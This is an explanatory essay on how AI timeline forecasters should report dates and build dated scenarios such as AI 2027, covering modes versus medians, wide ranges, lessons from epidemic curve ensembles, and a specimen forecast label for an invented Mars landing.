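The case for reporting a mode is that a scenario has to be set in some year, and readers can examine a specific, realistic possibility more easily than a distribution. In the argument over the title of *AI 2027*, one participant used the example of planning a project. Someone might expect a project to take six months, including delays, but describe only four months of work when asked for the steps. A colleague can follow and criticize the four-month version more easily, but the six-month figure is more useful for fitting the project into a larger plan.

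Eli Lifland's rough limit for using the mode was that it should fall between the 15th and 85th percentiles. The peak of Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 passed this test, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. A lognormal forecast fails it when σ is above about 1.04. Metaculus's very wide forecast of the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence would fail badly, because its mode would be below the 3rd percentile. The limit seems sensible, since a forecaster whose mode is that early considers arrival by then quite unlikely.

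The median is better for following a forecast over time, because it is usually steadier than the mode and doesn't depend on how the forecaster divides the calendar. The median can also be scored, unlike the exact mode.

But a median alone doesn't show the spread, which was Toby Ord's main concern in *Broad Timelines*. When Ord wrote the essay, Kokotajlo's median was four years away. Ord thought almost anyone who heard "4 years" would take it to mean three to five, a far narrower range than Kokotajlo's. Academics may intend a named year as a median, but Ord suspected that most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that the forecast was wrong.

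Ord argued that people should hold and report a wide range because well-informed experts disagree, and because the experts' own ranges are already wide. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years. (Ord defined this roughly as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.)

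A range can also lead to different decisions from a single date. Ord thought a new book would take about five years to have a real effect and saw about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI before then, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. Someone who planned only for an early arrival would abandon the book, while someone who planned only for 2038 would ignore the risk of the book coming too late.

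Ranges are harder to explain in conversation. A reader had found that most people thought "between 2030 and 2040" was vague and unhelpful, and asked what to tell friends who don't think in distributions. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out an arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This gives two points on the distribution without statistical terms, although "can't rule out" could mean anything from 1% to 40%. Another participant proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, much as American universities publish the range of the middle half of their students' test scores. The reader thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people.

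One reply accepted much of Ord's argument but maintained that most people should still focus on short timelines. Its author gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The author argued that work aimed at an early arrival does more good because fewer people are doing it now, the world will have changed less by then, and an early arrival is more dangerous. Such work would also remain fairly useful if AI came late, while plans for a late arrival would help less if it came early.

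The reply is compatible with a wide range because it concerns how much each possible date matters, not how likely it is. Suppose the importance of an arrival is inversely proportional to the waiting time, so that an arrival in 2 years matters five times as much as one in 10. In the lognormal example, half of the total importance then lies before 2.6 years, although the median is 5. (The same adjustment made 2.6 years the best answer for percentage errors.) A person could therefore report a median of 5 years and still reasonably devote half their effort to arrivals within 2.6 years.

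Ord agreed that governments and society should do more to prepare for an early arrival, but thought that people already working on AI risk might be neglecting projects that take five years or more. Another commenter replied that much of these people's research would be useful only if AI arrived late. The two disagreed partly about what those people are working on, which Ord admitted was hard to know.

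## How should a dated scenario be built and labelled?

A forecaster who has chosen a statistic for the date still needs to write a scenario. Kokotajlo posted his 2021 scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. "Median" doesn't strictly apply to a scenario, because a median is the middle of an ordered list and there is no single way to order whole futures.

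Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed Kokotajlo's scenario with him to see how it had turned out. The US and China fought over chip exports in 2022, two years earlier than in the scenario, and chatbots had more users by 2026 than Kokotajlo had predicted. But new chip factories took longer to build than in the scenario. Whether the scenario belonged to the slower or the faster half of possible futures depends on which of these developments one counts.

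Taking the median of each part separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks three stories are equally likely. In the first, AI automates coding in year 2 and all research in year 9. In the second, it does so in years 4 and 5, and in the third, in years 6 and 7. The median dates are year 4 for coding and year 7 for research, three years apart. But the gap is seven years in the first story and one year in the other two, so no story has a three-year gap, and the median gap is one year.

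Kokotajlo's description makes the scenario sound more like a mode. He wrote that he knew of no other story that was similarly detailed and clearly more plausible to him. By "median future" he may only have meant that the main dates were close to his medians. That claim makes sense because dates have an order.

### Why taking the median for each date hides the extremes

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they simulate an epidemic many times and get a different curve each time. They usually summarize the curves by taking the median and other percentiles separately for each date. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* that this hides how bad individual epidemics get.

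This happens because the curves peak at different times. Suppose there are ten equally likely epidemics. Each fills 5,000 hospital beds in one week, which is different for each epidemic, and 100 beds in every other week. In any given week, nine of the ten epidemics fill only 100 beds, so the median and the 75th percentile are both 100 every week. A hospital that prepared for the 75th percentile would run out of beds in all ten.

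A scenario writer who gives every month its median number of wars, shortages and political crises will make the same mistake. Lifland's upheaval has a 3% chance of happening in any month, so its median is zero every month. The problem is smaller for things that only increase. If AI's abilities make the same sudden jump in every story but on different dates, the median for each date also jumps suddenly, at the median date. (The average for each date would climb gradually, which doesn't happen in any of the stories.)

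The alternative is to keep each scenario whole. *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* (Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using Covid-19 projections for Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain. Five modelling teams supplied up to 100 simulated curves, which the researchers also reduced to percentiles for each date. The whole curves showed a wider range of outcomes, including a long upper tail that the percentiles captured poorly. This loss of information mattered less for short-term predictions than for long-term uncertainty and the risk of crossing a threshold. Forecasts of arrival dates are usually long-term, and they estimate when a threshold will be crossed.

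Whole curves are also easier to update. Sherratt and colleagues compared each curve with between 4 and 29 weeks of real data and gave more weight to those that fitted best. This narrowed the range and ruled out some epidemic shapes. A forecaster who keeps a hundred outlines could reweight them in the same way as events unfold.

### Three ways to choose a story

Suppose a writer draws five random stories about the first crewed landing on Mars. (A real exercise would need many more.)

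| Story | Landing (years from now) | Who lands first | Total distance from the other four dates (years) | Other stories with a different kind of lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Company | 37 | 2 |
| B | 12 | Company | 31 | 2 |
| C | 15 | Government agency | 28 | 3 |
| D | 20 | Company | 33 | 2 |
| E | 30 | Government agency | 63 | 3 |

One method is to choose a percentile, sort the stories by date and keep one near that percentile. For the median, that is story C. Its surprises are realistic for a landing at about that time because the writer drew them at random. But only about one draw in ten will fall between the 45th and 55th percentiles, so the writer needs many draws. The writer can save work by drawing short outlines, with a few dates and turning points, and writing out only the chosen one. The main weakness is that a story with an ordinary date can be unusual in other ways.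 In story C a government agency lands first, which happens in only two of the five stories.

Another method is to keep the story that is most similar, on average, to all the others, as Eikema and Aziz did with translations. This makes the writer less likely to choose an unusual story, but the writer has to decide how to measure similarity. If only dates matter, story C is still closest. If a difference in lander type counts as much as a gap of more than three years, story B is closest, and the landing moves from year 15 to year 12.

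This method can also remove the surprises again. In the earlier example with twenty possible surprises, each with a 10% chance, the story that has the most in common with the others is the one with no surprises. The writer would choose it even though 88% of the drawn stories contain at least one.

Juul and colleagues use one of several methods for finding the most central of a set of curves. They pick some curves at random and note their highest and lowest values on each date. Every curve that stays between these limits on every date gets a point. After many repetitions, the curve with the most points is the most central.

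Which curve is the most typical can depend on the data. *Functional data analysis characterizes the shapes of the first COVID-19 epidemic wave* ranks the death curves of Italian regions from most central to most extreme in each of three datasets. Lombardy was always among the most extreme. The order of the flatter curves was less stable, and Tuscany was always near the centre but was the median curve in only two of the datasets. It is therefore probably safer to call a scenario extreme than the most typical.

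The easiest method is to fix the date first and then write what is likely given that date. The writer gets the date they want, but the steps provide no evidence for it. The writer also has to keep the date in mind at every step, because it changes how likely other events are. Suppose a major setback has a 40% chance of happening. The milestone has a 10% chance of arriving within three years if the setback happens and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Among the futures in which the milestone arrives within three years, only 12% include the setback.

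Harms complains that *AI 2027* is unrealistically smooth. A partial answer is that a future in which AGI arrives in 2027 should be smoother than most, because serious delays would usually have pushed the arrival past 2027. But a writer who fixes the date and then always chooses the most likely event will leave out every setback with a 12% chance, even if there are ten such setbacks and at least one will probably happen. The story will then be too smooth even for a future in which AGI arrives that early.

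### A curve that was not typical of its date

The *AI 2027* team had a model that produced simulated futures, so they could have based one part of the scenario on a randomly chosen simulation. Instead, they used a simpler formula for their graph of the length of tasks AI could complete. Lifland had planned to replace the formula with a real simulation but ran out of time before publication.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal describes questioning the team about this graph for several weeks. Lifland then checked the curve against simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives on the scenario's date. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that the curve was "not closely representative" of those simulations, and apologized.

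The error mattered because people were using the graph to test the forecast. Kokotajlo had plotted a new AI model on the graph and called the result consistent with the prediction, though he said it was far too early to tell. Lifland later said that on a correct graph, the new models would have been slightly above the predicted trend instead of right on it. The wrong curve made the forecast look more accurate than it was.

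One commenter suggested the first of the methods above, which is to run the model until it produces a future close to the scenario and plot that. Kokotajlo agreed that the team should have done this, but said that it would have taken more time and that the simpler formula had seemed good enough given how uncertain the forecast was. titotal also complained that the graph didn't show which version of the model it came from or which forecaster's assumptions it used, both of which a label could have included.

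### Which year, and how many scenarios?

Lifland's rule was that a scenario's year should fall between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles, and that its authors should be open about it. The rule is imprecise because a calendar year covers a range of percentiles. In the lognormal approximation of Lifland's April 2025 forecast, the year 2027 runs from about the 10th percentile to about the 20th, so a scenario with AGI arriving in January 2027 would fail the rule and one with AGI arriving that December would pass.

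The rule works best for a single scenario. It excludes 30% of the forecaster's probability, which is a lot to ignore if the earliest arrivals are also the most dangerous. Meeting the rule also doesn't make a scenario likely. A scenario at the 16th percentile passes even though its author thinks there is an 84% chance that the milestone will arrive later or never, so openness matters as much as the limits.

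A forecaster with time to write several scenarios can cover more of the range. One way is to divide the distribution into three equally likely parts and set a scenario at the median of each, which puts the scenarios at about the 17th, 50th and 83rd percentiles. For the lognormal with a median of 5 years and a σ of 0.8, these are 2.3, 5 and 10.8 years.

The AI Futures Project has started a set like this. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team wants its scenarios to have different default dates because it is uncertain about timelines. A scenario's default date is when superintelligence would arrive if nobody slowed it down. *AI 2040* has a default date of 2030, the median forecast of its lead author, Thomas Larsen.

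The set still has no scenario with slow technical progress. In August 2026, Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030. Superintelligence is a much harder milestone, so Lifland probably expected it after 2030. Both scenarios would then fall in the early half of Lifland's distribution for superintelligence.

The 2040 in the title doesn't fill this gap, because it is the result of a policy. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander says the scenario assumes the US makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would. He adds that the AIs start the final push to superintelligence in 2040 only "for narrative flow", and that if they needed until 2100 to make it safe, people should let them wait. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that the authors see a 5% to 20% chance of something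 like the plan happening. The years 2027 and 2040 are therefore not the early and late ends of a forecast.

### Stating the conditions

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts are also conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. The team thought this would be more informative than trying to allow for every possible slowdown. That is reasonable, since a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if it doesn't, and people who understand the technology may know little about how likely governments are to act.

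To estimate when the milestone will probably arrive, a reader of a conditional forecast also needs the chance that the condition holds and a forecast for the case where it doesn't. If the condition is that no government slows AI down, and one does, nobody will be able to check the forecast against what happened. The wording of the condition can also be ambiguous. For example, "as fast as technically feasible" doesn't make clear whether the forecast allows for a war that destroys chip factories, which would delay AI without any government having decided to slow it.

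### A specimen label

Here is a label for an invented scenario about Mars.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Milestone | A person stands on the surface of Mars |
| Date of the forecast | 1 January 2027 |
| Whose view | The lead author's (the two co-authors' medians are 2036 and 2047) |
| 10th percentile | August 2032 |
| 50th percentile (median) | June 2039 |
| 90th percentile | September 2058 |
| Chance of never | 5%, included in the percentiles |
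| Most likely calendar year | 2035, with a probability of 6% |
| Condition | Yearly spending on crewed spaceflight stays at or above its 2026 level, after inflation (80% likely) |
| Date in the scenario | July 2035, the 27th percentile |
| How the authors chose the story | They fixed the date, then wrote what seemed likely given that date |

The numbers come from a lognormal distribution with a median of 12 years and a σ of 0.6, which covers the 95% of cases where the landing happens. If the chance that it never happens were above 10%, the forecast would have no 90th percentile, and the writer should state that in the label.

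The date of the forecast matters because forecasts can change quickly. In three months, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier. A reader who finds the scenario a year later needs to know how old the numbers are.

The label also needs to identify whose view it gives. The first footnote of *AI 2027*, which a commenter quotes under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, gives a single median for the whole team, "somewhat longer" than the scenario depicts. That phrase covered both Kokotajlo's median of 2028 and Lifland's of 2031.

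Readers need to see the probability next to the modal year to know how likely "most likely" is. In the specimen, 2035 is the most likely year, but it has only a 6% chance. If the forecast used five-year periods instead, the most likely one would be 2032 to 2036, with a 29% chance, so the label should also state the length of the period.

The condition also affects how readers should use the median. Spending has an 80% chance of holding up, and if it does, there is a 50% chance of a landing by June 2039. This contributes 40 percentage points to the overall chance of a landing by that date. The label doesn't cover what happens if spending falls, which could add between 0 and 20 points, so the overall chance is between 40% and 60%.

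Few people will read eleven rows, and many will see only the title, so the title could include the most important number, as in "Mars 2035 (27% chance of a landing by then)". This makes clear that 27% is the chance of a landing by July 2035. A title like "Mars 2035: a scenario with a 27% chance of happening this soon" could be read as giving the chance of the whole story, which is far smaller.
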